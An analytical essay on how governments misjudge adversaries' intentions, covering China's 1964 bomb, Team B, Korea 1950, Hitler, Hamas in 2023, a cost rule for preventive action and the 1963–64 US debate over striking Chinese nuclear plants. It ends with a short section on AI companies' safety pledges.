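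In their joint estimate of July 1963, *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*, the agencies conceded that China had begun a more ambitious programme in the late 1950s than they had thought likely, but they still expected China to use plutonium for its bomb.

In early August 1964 a satellite photographed a 325-foot tower at Lop Nur with bunkers and instrument sites around it. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), issued on 26 August, judged that the site could be ready in about two months. The analysts nevertheless thought a test unlikely before the end of the year, for these reasons:

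1. The only Chinese production reactor they had identified was at Baotou, and it had started no earlier than late 1963.
2. China would need at least eighteen months after that, and more likely two years, to have a device ready.
3. Unless China had another source of material, it could therefore not test before mid-1965.

The analysts wrote that it was "incongruous" to prepare a test site without having a device nearly ready. They considered whether China had a hidden reactor or a foreign supplier, and judged both unlikely. They also suggested that Chinese programmes often advanced unevenly, citing the "incomplete" diffusion plant at Lanzhou, which had in fact been making bomb material for months. This mistake helped them explain away the test site, which was the best evidence that they were also wrong about plutonium.

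The tower should have made them doubt their premise. Suppose, with invented figures, that before seeing it they gave odds of 1 to 19, or 5 percent, that China had bomb material from somewhere other than Baotou. If a nearly finished test site was five times as likely with such a source as without one, the odds should have risen to 5 to 19, or about 21 percent. Baotou would still have been the more likely source, but they would have had good reason to look at Lanzhou again.

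Some people did object. Albert and Richard Latter, two prominent nuclear advisers, told the CIA's head of science that his analysts were wrong to assume the bomb would use plutonium. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, doubted that the Chinese would put up a test tower unless they were about to use it. He also had agents' reports that the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, had spoken of a test in October.

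In September the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, said that China could test at almost any time. CIA analysts replied that the weight of the evidence pointed to a date after 1964, unless China had an undiscovered reactor. They gave up that argument on 15 October, the day before China tested, when CIA scientists wrote that a test could come at any time and would probably come within six to eight months.

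American aircraft collected fallout, and its chemistry showed that the device had used uranium. Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, later judged the design more advanced than that of the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima, as Burr (2000) reports in *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program*. The agencies still found it hard to believe that the Lanzhou plant had fully enriched the uranium. The CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (February 1965) suggested that the plant had only partly enriched it and that China had completed the enrichment by an electromagnetic process.

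The mistake did little harm because Washington had decided not to attack. But Robert Johnson, who thought in 1964 that the Lanzhou plant might never be finished, had considered whether a sabotage team from Taiwan could destroy Baotou. If it had succeeded, China would still have had Lanzhou, which made its bomb material, and a new reason to retaliate.

American analysts later mistook a similar gap in their knowledge for evidence of China's intentions. In the autumn of 1966 China began to deploy the Dong Feng-2, a medium-range missile that could reach Japan, but American intelligence did not detect the deployment. In March 1972 the Defense Intelligence Agency said that China could have deployed the missile but had apparently never intended to.

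### Did Soviet planners accept mutual vulnerability?

In the 1970s mirror-imaging became an accusation in American politics. Many American strategists thought peace depended on mutual vulnerability, because neither superpower would start a nuclear war if it could not protect its people from retaliation. When Moscow agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, some of these strategists concluded that Soviet leaders had come to think the same way.

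Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, thought they were projecting. In a 1977 essay he argued that civilian scientists and economists had shaped American nuclear strategy, while Soviet strategy came from generals, who wrote about nuclear war as something to fight and win. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost perhaps 60 million people since 1914 to wars, famine and purges, and so might accept much greater losses than Americans would. He believed Moscow had accepted the 1972 treaty because it feared that the United States would build better defences.

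The year before, the CIA had let outside experts challenge its estimate of Soviet forces using the same secret files. Pipes led the panel on Soviet objectives in the exercise, which became known as Team B. The panel accused the agencies of mirror-imaging and concluded that Moscow was seeking superiority and the ability to win a nuclear war. Critics objected that the organisers had picked panellists known for a darker view of the Soviet threat, and the panel acknowledged this selection in its own report. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and CIA analyst, answered Pipes by citing articles from the Soviet general staff's confidential journal, in which officers recognised that neither side could escape retaliation.

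Later evidence supports Pipes on doctrine but not on what Soviet leaders were prepared to risk. Soviet generals did plan to fight a nuclear war if one came, and they never made mutual vulnerability a goal. But in interviews with former Soviet officers published by Burr and Savranskaya, a general described a 1972 exercise at which the leadership heard that an American strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry. When the officers asked Brezhnev to press a button to launch practice missiles, he trembled and asked the defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. American officers also planned attacks on Soviet missiles, and this didn't make their presidents any less afraid of nuclear war.

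The panel's weapons forecasts were poor. It thought the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had about 235. The panel also found no sign that the Soviet navy had a new way of detecting submarines without using sound. It found this hard to understand given how much Moscow had spent on the problem, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed such a system unseen. Finding the system would certainly have confirmed the panel's fears, so not finding it should have eased them a little. The agencies' forecasts were not much better. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since 1976, after assuming for years that it was growing.

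Soviet civil defence shows that mirror-imaging can alarm observers as well as reassure them. The United States had largely given up on shelters by the 1970s, so an American who judged the Soviet programme by his own government's motives might well have concluded that Moscow was preparing to start a war. But the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people after the German invasion of 1941, so it could want shelters without planning to attack anyone.

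American estimators erred on the side of reassurance in September 1962, when they judged that Moscow would probably not put nuclear missiles in Cuba, even though Soviet arms shipments to the island were accelerating. The missiles were already arriving. Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, defends the estimate, for which he was largely responsible as head of the CIA's estimating board. He argues that the analysts had weighed the risks properly and that Khrushchev had not. Khrushchev did have to withdraw the missiles, which supports Kent's view of the risks. But the estimators had to predict what Khrushchev would do, which required knowing how large the risks looked from Moscow.

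### When armies believe in different ways of winning

Military threats can fail for a similar reason. In *The Military Lens*, Twomey (2010) argues that governments are likely to misread each other when their armed forces have different *theories of victory*, meaning beliefs about which weapons and strategies win wars. A government usually makes threats with the forces it considers most powerful. If the other side has a low opinion of those forces, it will see the threat as weak and think it can probably win.

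Twomey's main example is Korea in 1950. China largely disregarded American threats of nuclear and strategic air attack because it regarded nuclear weapons as paper tigers. Washington put little faith in China's threats to intervene, which relied on "People's War", Mao's doctrine of wearing down a stronger enemy with large numbers of committed soldiers. Twomey thinks each side's contempt for the other's doctrine contributed significantly to the war's outbreak and escalation.

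Suppose Washington believes that if China intervenes, American bombers give it a 70 percent chance of defeat, while Chinese generals put the chance at 30 percent. If China is willing to fight whenever it thinks the chance of defeat is below 50 percent, the American threat will fail even though Beijing knows Washington means it. Each side is judging the other's forces by its own experience of war, which is a form of mirror-imaging.

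For comparison, Twomey examines the Taiwan Strait in the same years. China and the United States had fairly similar ideas about naval war, they understood each other's signals, and China postponed its invasion of Taiwan. Comparing the same two governments helps rule out other explanations, and Twomey finds a similar contrast in the Middle East between 1956 and 1973. However, China had almost no navy in 1950, so it might have postponed the invasion simply because the American fleet was in the way, even if the two governments had not shared ideas about naval war.

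Chinese leaders were not obviously wrong to discount American nuclear threats in Korea, since the United States never carried them out. Twomey's account suggests that when Mao called the bomb a paper tiger, he was partly making a military judgement, not only putting on a show of confidence.

### What leaders notice and what agencies count

People in the same government also disagree about which evidence matters. Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, along with interviews, to find out what American and British observers relied on when they judged an adversary's plans. She compared three theses:

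- The *capabilities thesis* expects observers to judge by the adversary's armed forces, especially by whether they are growing.
- The *behaviour thesis* expects them to judge by other costly acts, such as invading a country, withdrawing from one or signing a binding treaty.
- The *selective attention thesis*, which is her own, expects the answer to depend on who is looking. Leaders notice what fits their expectations and what is vivid, meaning concrete, personal and emotionally involving. Intelligence agencies, which spend most of their effort tracking weapons, judge by weapons.

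Her first case is President Jimmy Carter's view of the Soviet Union from 1977 to 1980. In February 1978 his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent him a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant but did not mention Soviet military capabilities. Brzezinski soon decided that the Soviet intervention in Ethiopia was part of a larger plan, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought Moscow was only taking an opportunity.

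Carter hesitated between them until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. He had met Brezhnev in Vienna six months earlier and thought they had reached an understanding, so he took the invasion partly as a personal betrayal. Vance saw the invasion as an aberration with a mainly defensive motive.

In Ronald Reagan's second term, the hawks disagreed among themselves. Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, changed their minds about Moscow after the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, began to withdraw from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections at home. Reagan also gave great weight to his four summits with Gorbachev and to small favours, such as exit permits for people Reagan had named. His former defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, thought that neither the withdrawal nor a treaty abolishing a class of missiles showed that Moscow had given up its aggressive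 designs.

Yarhi-Milo's British case covers 1934 to 1939. In September 1938, after meeting Hitler, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain wrote that Hitler had struck him as a man "who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Chamberlain concluded that no Nazi assurance was worth anything only when Germany invaded the rest of Czechoslovakia the following March, breaking a promise Hitler had made to him personally.

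The intelligence reports, by contrast, relied mainly on military capabilities. British military chiefs judged German plans largely by the pace of rearmament, and in April 1938 they thought Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. The American agencies disagreed about Soviet aims in the 1970s, but all of them based their arguments on Soviet military strength. The agencies treated Gorbachev's concessions as tactical until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan had changed his mind. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell that November, they still warned that the Warsaw Pact might attack Western Europe without provocation.

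Yarhi-Milo concludes that her own thesis fits the evidence best. None of the leaders relied mainly on weapons counts to judge long-term plans, and the agencies seldom used costly acts as evidence. The invasions of Afghanistan and Czechoslovakia did change minds, which gives the behaviour thesis some support, but they were also vivid and felt personal to the leaders concerned. She also finds that the agencies reasoned in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces and then using those estimates as evidence of Soviet intentions.

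The leaders had their own kind of mirror-imaging. Jack Matlock, Reagan's ambassador in Moscow, explained their trust in personal impressions by saying that people who reach the top of one political system know how decisions are made in other countries too. That confidence served Reagan fairly well, but Chamberlain had it too when he misjudged Hitler.

Yarhi-Milo did not test whether the observers were right. She says that would have required first establishing what German and Soviet leaders believed their own intentions were. A president therefore cannot use her study to decide whether to trust a summit or an intelligence estimate. All three cases also involve democracies judging dictatorships. In Britain the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, so the military chiefs may have counted weapons partly because that was their job.

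### Do the remedies work?

Intelligence agencies have tried to train their analysts out of these mistakes. The best-known method is *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists all the plausible hypotheses and all the important evidence, marks which items count against which hypothesis, and prefers the hypothesis with the least against it. People more often pick a favourite and collect support for it. For the August 1964 estimate, a simple version might have looked like this:

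| Evidence | If the bomb needed plutonium from Baotou | If Lanzhou had already made enough uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Test tower nearly ready | Surprising | Expected |
| Reports that Zhou had spoken of an October test | Surprising | Expected |
| Taiwan's belief that Lanzhou was active | Surprising | Expected |
| Lanzhou building apparently too small | Expected | Surprising |
| Plutonium in every earlier first test | Expected | Surprising |

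This would have shown that the case for plutonium was weaker than it looked, but it would not have settled the question, because some items deserve more weight than others. The method could also have helped only if someone had thought of the hypothesis in the right-hand column. The analysts of 1964 listed alternatives, but a working plant at Lanzhou was not among them.

Experiments on the method are discouraging. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues asked people to investigate an explosion on an American battleship. The method reduced the tendency to favour an early hypothesis, but only among participants with no experience of intelligence analysis. In 2018 David Mandel and colleagues reported a test in which 50 intelligence analysts, some of whom had just learned the method, judged the probabilities of several hypotheses in a made-up problem with a known correct answer. The trained analysts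 were slightly less accurate than the others. In a related paper the following year, Mandeep Dhami and colleagues found that analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps.

Mandel's team got much better results by adjusting each analyst's probabilities afterwards so that they added up to 100 percent, then averaging them across analysts. Together, these steps cut the average error by 61 percent. Training in probability also seems to help. In forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence from 2011, volunteers who took about an hour of such training were roughly 6 to 11 percent more accurate than those who did not. Most tournament questions had clear answers within a year or so, which is seldom true of questions about a government's long-term plans.

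Averaging also does little to correct a mistake that most of the group shares. Suppose that in August 1964 eight analysts who assumed plutonium had put the chance of a test that year at 10 percent, and two who did not had put it at 70 percent. The average would have been 22 percent, better than the majority's figure but still a forecast of no test. To do much better, the agencies would have needed more people who, like Whiting and the Latters, did not share the assumption. Team B was an attempt to bring in dissenters, but its organisers chose critics who nearly all leaned the same way, so it mostly replaced one shared assumption with another.

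A simpler remedy is to ask whether you would have judged the evidence the same way if it had pointed in the other direction. In 1984 Charles Lord and colleagues tested this by giving studies of the death penalty to students with strong opinions about it. Asking the students this question about each study made them noticeably more even-handed, while telling them to be fair made little difference. Weinberger could have asked himself what he would have concluded if Gorbachev had refused to leave Afghanistan.

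Better methods inside the intelligence agencies may not influence the people who make the decisions. Shultz said he had little confidence in the intelligence reports on the Soviet Union, and both he and Reagan relied mainly on what they had seen for themselves. A leader who intends to rely on his own impressions can at least write down, before the first meeting, what the other side would have to do to change his mind.

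## When hostile words were sincere, and what each kind of error costs

Leaders who talk wildly about war sometimes do start one, though Mao's remarks about nuclear war, taken alone, might suggest that they seldom do. One of the clearest examples involves the same Chinese government, seven years before Mao's Moscow speech.

| | Aggressive conduct | Cautious conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening words | China before it entered the Korean War, 1950; Hitler in *Mein Kampf*; Hamas before October 2023 | Mao on nuclear war |
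| Calm words | Russia before it invaded Ukraine, 2021–22; Hitler's speeches, 1933–38 | West Germany's promises on unification, 1990 |

In the winter of 2021–22, Russian officials denied that they planned to invade Ukraine. *Behavior Over Mind*, a paper from the Israeli research institute JISS, describes how the Russian army meanwhile moved fuel, ammunition and medical supplies forward, brought up bridging equipment and left its units in place. In 1990, by contrast, the West German government promised that a united Germany would accept its border with Poland, own no nuclear weapons and cut its armed forces to 370,000. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, feared a revival of German ambitions, but Germany kept all three promises.

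The number of cases in each cell doesn't measure how common that kind of case is, because people remember the warnings that came true and forget most of the angry speeches that led nowhere.

### China's warnings over Korea

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. By late September an American-led United Nations force had driven the invaders back to the 38th parallel, the old dividing line, and Washington had to decide how far beyond it to send its troops.

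K. M. Panikkar, the Indian ambassador in Beijing, reported that Chinese leaders strongly favoured intervening if UN forces crossed the line. He said this was because they believed the Americans meant to carry the war into Manchuria, the Chinese region next to Korea, and restore the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek to power. Kirk passed the report on from Moscow after hearing it from a British colleague (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*, 1950).

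At the start of October Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, said publicly that China would not stand idle if imperialists invaded its neighbour. The China Mail in Hong Kong reported this on 2 October in *China Not to Allow Invasion of Neighbour* (1950). On 3 October Zhou called in Panikkar. Two days later Webb (1950), in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, relayed Zhou's message that China would send troops into North Korea if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. South Korean troops had already crossed, so Zhou was in effect telling Washington how it could still avoid a war with China.

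Officials in Washington had reasons to doubt the warning. President Harry Truman thought Panikkar had often taken the Chinese Communists' side, and the United Nations was about to vote on Korea, so the warning might have been an attempt to sway the vote. China had also not intervened in August, when it had its best opportunity because the UN force held only a corner of the peninsula. Zhou may have been less definite than Webb's telegram suggests. According to the summary of the Chinese record in the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), he said that China would "take charge of the issue".

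Mao himself was wavering. In a message to Stalin from the same few days, published by the Wilson Center, he wrote that China had planned to send several divisions but now feared extremely serious consequences. He said his troops were very poorly equipped and the Americans might force them to retreat. An American who read every secret paper in Beijing on 3 October would have found that the government was threatening to fight but, for the moment, was inclined not to.

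American troops crossed the parallel about a week after Zhou's meeting with Panikkar. Beijing repeated that it could not "stand idly by". Wilkinson (1950), in *The Consul General at Hong Kong (Wilkinson) to the Secretary of State*, reported that the news caused a flurry in the gold market but did not change the general opinion in Hong Kong that China was unlikely to fight. According to LAist, the CIA told the White House on 12 October that it saw "no convincing indication" of a coming intervention.

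Chinese armies began crossing into Korea a week later. Brookings' *Catastrophe on the Yalu* says that even when UN troops captured Chinese soldiers, the intelligence chief for General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander, dismissed them as a few experts or advisers. In late November a huge Chinese offensive routed the UN force and drove it out of North Korea. Most of the roughly 36,000 Americans who died in the war died after China entered it.

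*(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko, 2007) finds that even American officials who doubted that China would intervene grew more worried as the threats and intelligence reports came in, and that a few in the State Department were seriously concerned about crossing the parallel. Their worry was not enough to change the decision to cross. An official who saw a 50 percent chance that Zhou would carry out his threat would have had to weigh that risk of war with China against the chance to unify Korea.

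### Hitler's book and Hitler's speeches

In *Mein Kampf* (1925–26), Hitler wrote that Germany needed land in the east and should take it from Russia and its neighbours. He also called France Germany's mortal enemy. In February 1933, days after he became chancellor, he told his generals privately that he might use Germany's new strength to conquer living space in the east.

Hitler's public speeches were very different. In May 1933 he told the German parliament that Germany would disband its whole army if its neighbours did the same. In September 1938 he said that the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, was his last territorial demand in Europe. So an observer who wanted to take him at his word still had to decide which of his statements to believe.

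Sir Horace Rumbold, the British ambassador in Berlin, judged Hitler's intentions by Mein Kampf. In April 1933 he sent London a long summary of the book and warned against hoping that Hitler would seriously modify his views. Others had some reason to think that a book written by an agitator in the 1920s would not bind a head of government. In 1961 the historian A. J. P. Taylor still argued that Hitler's plans for the east were mostly daydreams and that he acted on opportunities as they arose. The invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 makes it hard to believe that the plans were daydreams, though Taylor had a better case that opportunity determined Hitler's timing.

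Refusing to disown hostile words does not distinguish Hitler from Mao, because both men did it. Hitler never disowned Mein Kampf. In February 1936 the French journalist Bertrand de Jouvenel asked him why he had not corrected its passages about France. Hitler replied that he was a politician, not a writer, and would make his corrections in his foreign policy. About a week after the interview appeared, he sent troops into the Rhineland, the border region that Germany had promised to keep demilitarised. Mao, talking to Edgar Snow in 1965, also declined to disown his reported remark about 300 million dead.

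Rearmament was better evidence of Germany's intentions. By 1938 military spending took nearly a fifth of national income, far more than Germany needed just to end the humiliation of the 1919 peace treaty. But in 1933 or 1934 Germany was still so weak that a nationalist who wanted only equality with France would also have begun to rearm. Rumbold was right early because he took Mein Kampf seriously before military spending could confirm its aims.

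### Hamas before October 2023

In 2022 Israeli intelligence obtained a plan by Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, for a large cross-border assault. Shapira (2025), a retired Israeli intelligence colonel, reports in *Early Warning Revisited* that military intelligence officials judged the plan "imaginary" because they thought Hamas could not carry it out. Senior Hamas figures had also repeatedly said they intended to attack. On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies broke through the border in many places, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

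Shapira describes the assumptions behind the mistake. Israeli commanders believed that the fighting of May 2021 had shown Hamas how badly another war would hurt it. They trusted a new barrier, above and below ground, and a dense network of sensors. Israel also let Qatari money into Gaza and Gazan labourers into Israel, which seemed to give Hamas a reason to keep the peace. Hamas had stayed out of two recent rounds of fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, a smaller group in Gaza, which supported this view.

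Israeli intelligence warned political leaders during 2023 that the country's enemies had become less afraid of it. But, as Shapira notes, it apparently did not apply this warning to Gaza, and the head of military intelligence research expected trouble from the north. The New York Times later reported that in July 2023 an Israeli signals analyst had warned that a Hamas exercise closely followed the captured plan, and that a colonel had set the analyst's warning aside.

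The Israelis reasoned, much as Robert Johnson had about China, that a weak party with a lot to lose would not attack a far stronger one. But their argument depended on a much more specific assumption about what the other side wanted. Johnson had to assume only that Mao wanted his state to survive, while the Israelis had to assume that Hamas's leaders valued quiet, money and work permits more than the war they kept promising, which evidence of Israel's military strength could not show.

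Still, the captured plan was not proof, because armies draw up many plans they never use, as NATO and the Warsaw Pact both did. JISS argues that such a document should make analysts look harder for matching preparations and give more weight to any they find. That would have been sensible in 2022 even for an officer who thought the plan was probably a fantasy.

### What did the sincere threats have in common?

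| Threat | What the speaker threatened | Condition | Matching preparations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, October 1950 | To send troops into Korea | American troops cross the parallel | Large armies in Manchuria |
| Hitler, *Mein Kampf* | To take land in eastern Europe | None | Rapid rearmament after 1933 |
| Hamas, 2022–23 | To attack Israel | None | Training that followed the plan |
| Khrushchev on Berlin, 1958 | To give East Germany control of the routes to West Berlin | Western troops still there after six months | Little |
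| Mao in Moscow, 1957 | Nothing in particular | A war started by the West | None, since China had no bomb |

Attaching a condition does not make a threat sincere. Khrushchev's threat over Berlin was specific and had a deadline, but he let the deadline pass. Hitler and Hamas were sincere and attached no conditions. A condition is still useful because the listener can avoid the danger by meeting it. Washington could have avoided whatever risk there was in Zhou's warning by sending only South Koreans north.

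In this small group of threats, chosen with hindsight, preparations best distinguish the sincere ones. Mao's remarks had almost none of the signs of a sincere threat. He didn't name an enemy he would attack or a date, and he had no nuclear weapons to prepare.

People at the time could see most of the preparations, but each had an innocent explanation. More than two-thirds of the Chinese force that first entered Korea had been near the border since July, and could equally have been there to guard Manchuria. Hamas's exercises could have been for show.

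Suppose an American official in September 1950 put the odds of Chinese intervention at 1 to 4 (the figures here are invented). If a China that meant to fight was twice as likely as one that didn't to send a warning as precise as Zhou's, and three times as likely to mass so many troops, the odds would rise to 6 to 4, or 60 percent. That is too high, because a bluffing government would also have moved troops to make its warning convincing, so the two pieces of evidence are not independent. But even a 40 percent chance would have been a good reason to stop at the 38th parallel. The war ended in 1953 with the front line near the parallel anyway.

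### The argument that nobody can know intentions

Some scholars think it is a mistake to rely on such estimates at all. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer made uncertainty about intentions one of five assumptions from which he concluded that great powers will compete for power even if all of them want only to survive. Rosato has since defended the assumption in detail. Put together, their argument runs roughly like this:

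1. Only a few people know what a government plans, and outsiders cannot see into their minds.
2. Outsiders must therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as speeches, treaties and weapons. An aggressive government has good reason to imitate a peaceful one, so this evidence fits both.
3. Even a correct reading may soon be out of date, because leaders and circumstances change.
4. No world government will rescue a state that guesses wrong, and its mistake may be fatal.
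5. A prudent state therefore prepares for what others are able to do, not for what they seem to plan.

The Korean case gives Rosato's claim that intentions are hidden in leaders' minds more support than it needs, because on 3 October Mao himself had not settled on a decision. Spies can help in judging intentions, but they do not remove the uncertainty. The Israelis had a copy of their enemy's plan and still misjudged what the enemy would do.

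The claim about imitation is weaker, because an aggressor would have to give up too much to imitate some acts. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by half a million men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Andrew Kydd, one of Rosato's critics, treats Gorbachev's concessions as signals that a Soviet leader bent on expansion would not have sent. The Soviet Union still had an enormous army, and its leaders may only have wanted a respite, but that explanation became less likely with each division they withdrew.

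As Rosato's supporters point out, a state's intentions can change overnight. Building an army takes longer, and Hitler needed six years to build one that could invade Poland. A state that watches for military preparations may therefore have time to respond to a change of plan, though Israel had very little time in 2023, when the attackers only had to cross a fence.

Misjudging a new power can be fatal, whether a government trusts it too much or too little. A government that treats every capable neighbour as an enemy may start the war it fears, or frighten a peaceful neighbour into arming. Capability is also harder to judge than the argument suggests. In 1964 American analysts did not know what China's bomb was made of.

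Even when a government can't be confident about another state's intentions, a 5 percent chance of attack calls for a different policy than a 50 percent chance. Taken at face value, Mearsheimer and Rosato's conclusion supports keeping strong forces and watching carefully. It doesn't support striking first, because that requires an estimate of what the other side will do, and they say a government cannot trust such an estimate.

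### When preventive action pays

Let *p* be the probability that the other side has hostile plans, *L* the loss if it carries them out, *s* the share of that loss that preventive action would avert, and *C* the cost of acting. Preventive action pays only if

*p* × *L* × *s* > *C*, which means *p* > *C* / (*L* × *s*)

This applies to any measure, from posting guards to bombing a reactor or sabotaging a rival's AI data centre. The probability that justifies action can differ enormously between measures.

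Suppose a successful assault from Gaza would do Israel 1,000 units of harm, and a few extra battalions at the border would prevent half of it. If the burden of keeping them there for a year is equivalent to 2 units, they are worth it whenever the chance of such an assault that year is above 0.4 percent. Israeli officers could therefore have been almost certain that the Hamas plan was a fantasy and still have manned the border properly.

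Even small precautions add up, because a country has many possible enemies and a limited number of troops. False alarms also wear people out. In the spring of 1973, Israel raised its readiness for an Egyptian attack that did not come. This probably made its leaders slower to mobilise that October, when Egypt attacked.

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows the opposite error. According to JISS, American analysts combined a strong assumption about Saddam Hussein's intentions with ambiguous evidence of weapons and became overconfident. The invaders found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme. Nearly 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and the violence that followed. When *C* is that large, a government needs far better evidence than it needs to send soldiers to a fence.

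### The debate over striking China's nuclear plants

Kennedy began with a very high estimate of *L*. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy told the director of central intelligence that the president thought a nuclear China would upset world politics so badly as to be "intolerable". William Foster, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, later recalled Kennedy thinking aloud about sending "kind of an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese plants. Burr and Richelson point out that nobody had yet given Kennedy a systematic study of what a Chinese bomb would change or what an attack would achieve.

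The Joint Chiefs of Staff were more worried about *C*. In April 1963 they listed ways to force China to accept a test ban, from propaganda through blockade and sabotage to a nuclear attack on a selected target. But their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, a noted hawk, called it "unrealistic to use overt military force". If the United States acted alone, it risked retaliation and a wider war. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation might persuade China to give in quickly.

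The White House therefore kept asking Moscow. In May 1963 Bundy proposed a private exchange of views on China to Ambassador Dobrynin, who changed the subject to American plans for a NATO nuclear fleet. At a White House meeting in June, according to a diary entry that Burr published, Foster said that the Chinese could be handled with Soviet help, even if it took "an accidental drop on their facilities". In July Kennedy told Averell Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He would have struggled to explain to other Communists why he was helping Washington attack one of their own.

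Taiwan was much keener, and in September 1963 Chiang Kai-shek's son, General Chiang Ching-kuo, came to Washington and proposed commando raids. Kennedy asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach Baotou without being shot down, and said he did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack.

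Robert Johnson's April 1964 study, *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, dealt mainly with *s*, which the enthusiasts had tended to treat as 1. Johnson accepted that American aircraft could destroy the plants Washington knew about, but he doubted that it knew about all of them. Photographs could not identify research laboratories, which might look like any other building, and China's scientists would survive and could start again. At best, he thought, an attack would put the plants out of operation for "perhaps four to five" years. The United States would then have to decide whether to attack again in worse conditions.

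Johnson was right about the missing targets. He named Baotou and Lanzhou as the known production sites, but that April a third complex, at Jiuquan, was already making the nuclear components of the first bomb. Workers assembled the test device there in August. An attack on Baotou and Lanzhou that summer could have cut off China's supply of enriched uranium but might not have stopped the October test.

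Some invented numbers illustrate how much this mattered. Suppose a hostile nuclear China would cause a loss of 100 over the next twenty years, and an attack would cause a loss of 5. If the attack ended the Chinese programme for good, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of hostile plans was above 5 percent. But a five-year delay averts only a quarter of a danger spread evenly over twenty years. If there was also only an even chance of hitting enough of the right targets, *s* falls to one eighth, and the attack is worthwhile only if the chance of hostile plans is above 40 percent. Soviet cooperation that cut the loss from an attack to 2 would lower this threshold to 16 percent, which helps explain why Kennedy sought Moscow's cooperation so persistently.

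Johnson also considered a harm that the simple rule leaves out. Even if China was peaceful, its bomb could encourage India, and then perhaps Japan, to build their own. If we value this harm at 10, the same attack is worthwhile when the chance of hostile plans is above 30 percent. George Rathjens of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency argued in December 1964 that Johnson had given too little weight to the benefit of preventing this harm. Rathjens also thought Johnson had underestimated the danger to the United States, which would suffer far more than China from losing its two or three largest cities.

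An attack could also make China more hostile. Johnson expected the Chinese to portray it as proof of American aggression and as a white nation's attempt to keep others weak, and they might retaliate against Taiwan. If the attack raised the chance of later Chinese hostility by 20 percentage points, it would add 17.5 to the harm over the years it did not cover, which is more than the 12.5 it could prevent even if China were certain to be hostile.

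Johnson concluded that a Chinese bomb did not matter enough to justify great political damage or high military risks. He left room for covert action, preferably in response to Chinese aggression, and thought a hundred men dropped from the air might briefly overpower the guards at one plant. He also conceded to the hawks that if the United States was going to act, it would do better to act early, because once China had a stockpile, the United States would have to attack airfields and missile sites as well as factories.

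On 15 September 1964 Bundy, the secretaries of state and defence and the director of central intelligence agreed that letting China test was better than attacking it unprovoked and alone. They left open the possibility of attacking the nuclear plants if fighting with China broke out for other reasons, and of acting jointly with Moscow. President Lyndon Johnson approved the same day. Ten days later Bundy raised the subject with Dobrynin again. The ambassador replied that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against the Soviet Union or the United States.

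Robert Johnson's analysis may have influenced the decision not to attack, but there were other reasons. The president was running as the peace candidate, and he wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. Bundy later described the discussions under Kennedy as talk rather than serious planning, which is hard to reconcile with the Joint Chiefs' bombing plan. Burr and Richelson think an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. The decision was also sound given what officials knew in 1964. An attack would have delayed China's bomb by five years at best, which made sense only if they were much surer of China's hostility than their evidence allowed.

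Waiting had a drawback, as Johnson had warned. By early 1965 China had tested a bomb and could make more, and American planners could no longer hope to remove the threat by destroying a few factories. But they could now watch what China did with its weapons, and the United States still had overwhelming forces to respond with if China used them.

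## AI companies: safety pledges, race talk and conduct

US officials wanted to know what one government would do with one weapon. The intentions of a *frontier developer*, a company or state body that trains some of the world's most capable AI models, are messier to judge. When such a company warns that AI is dangerous, investors, recruits, customers and regulators all hear it. An investor may conclude that the product is powerful, a young researcher that the company would be a responsible employer, and a regulator that it would accept new rules.

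The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude) warned about AI's risks while releasing bigger models and filing to sell shares. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation, and in the same week OpenAI's leaders proposed an international coordinating body. Sincere companies would have published these proposals, but so might companies that only wanted to look responsible before selling shares to the public.

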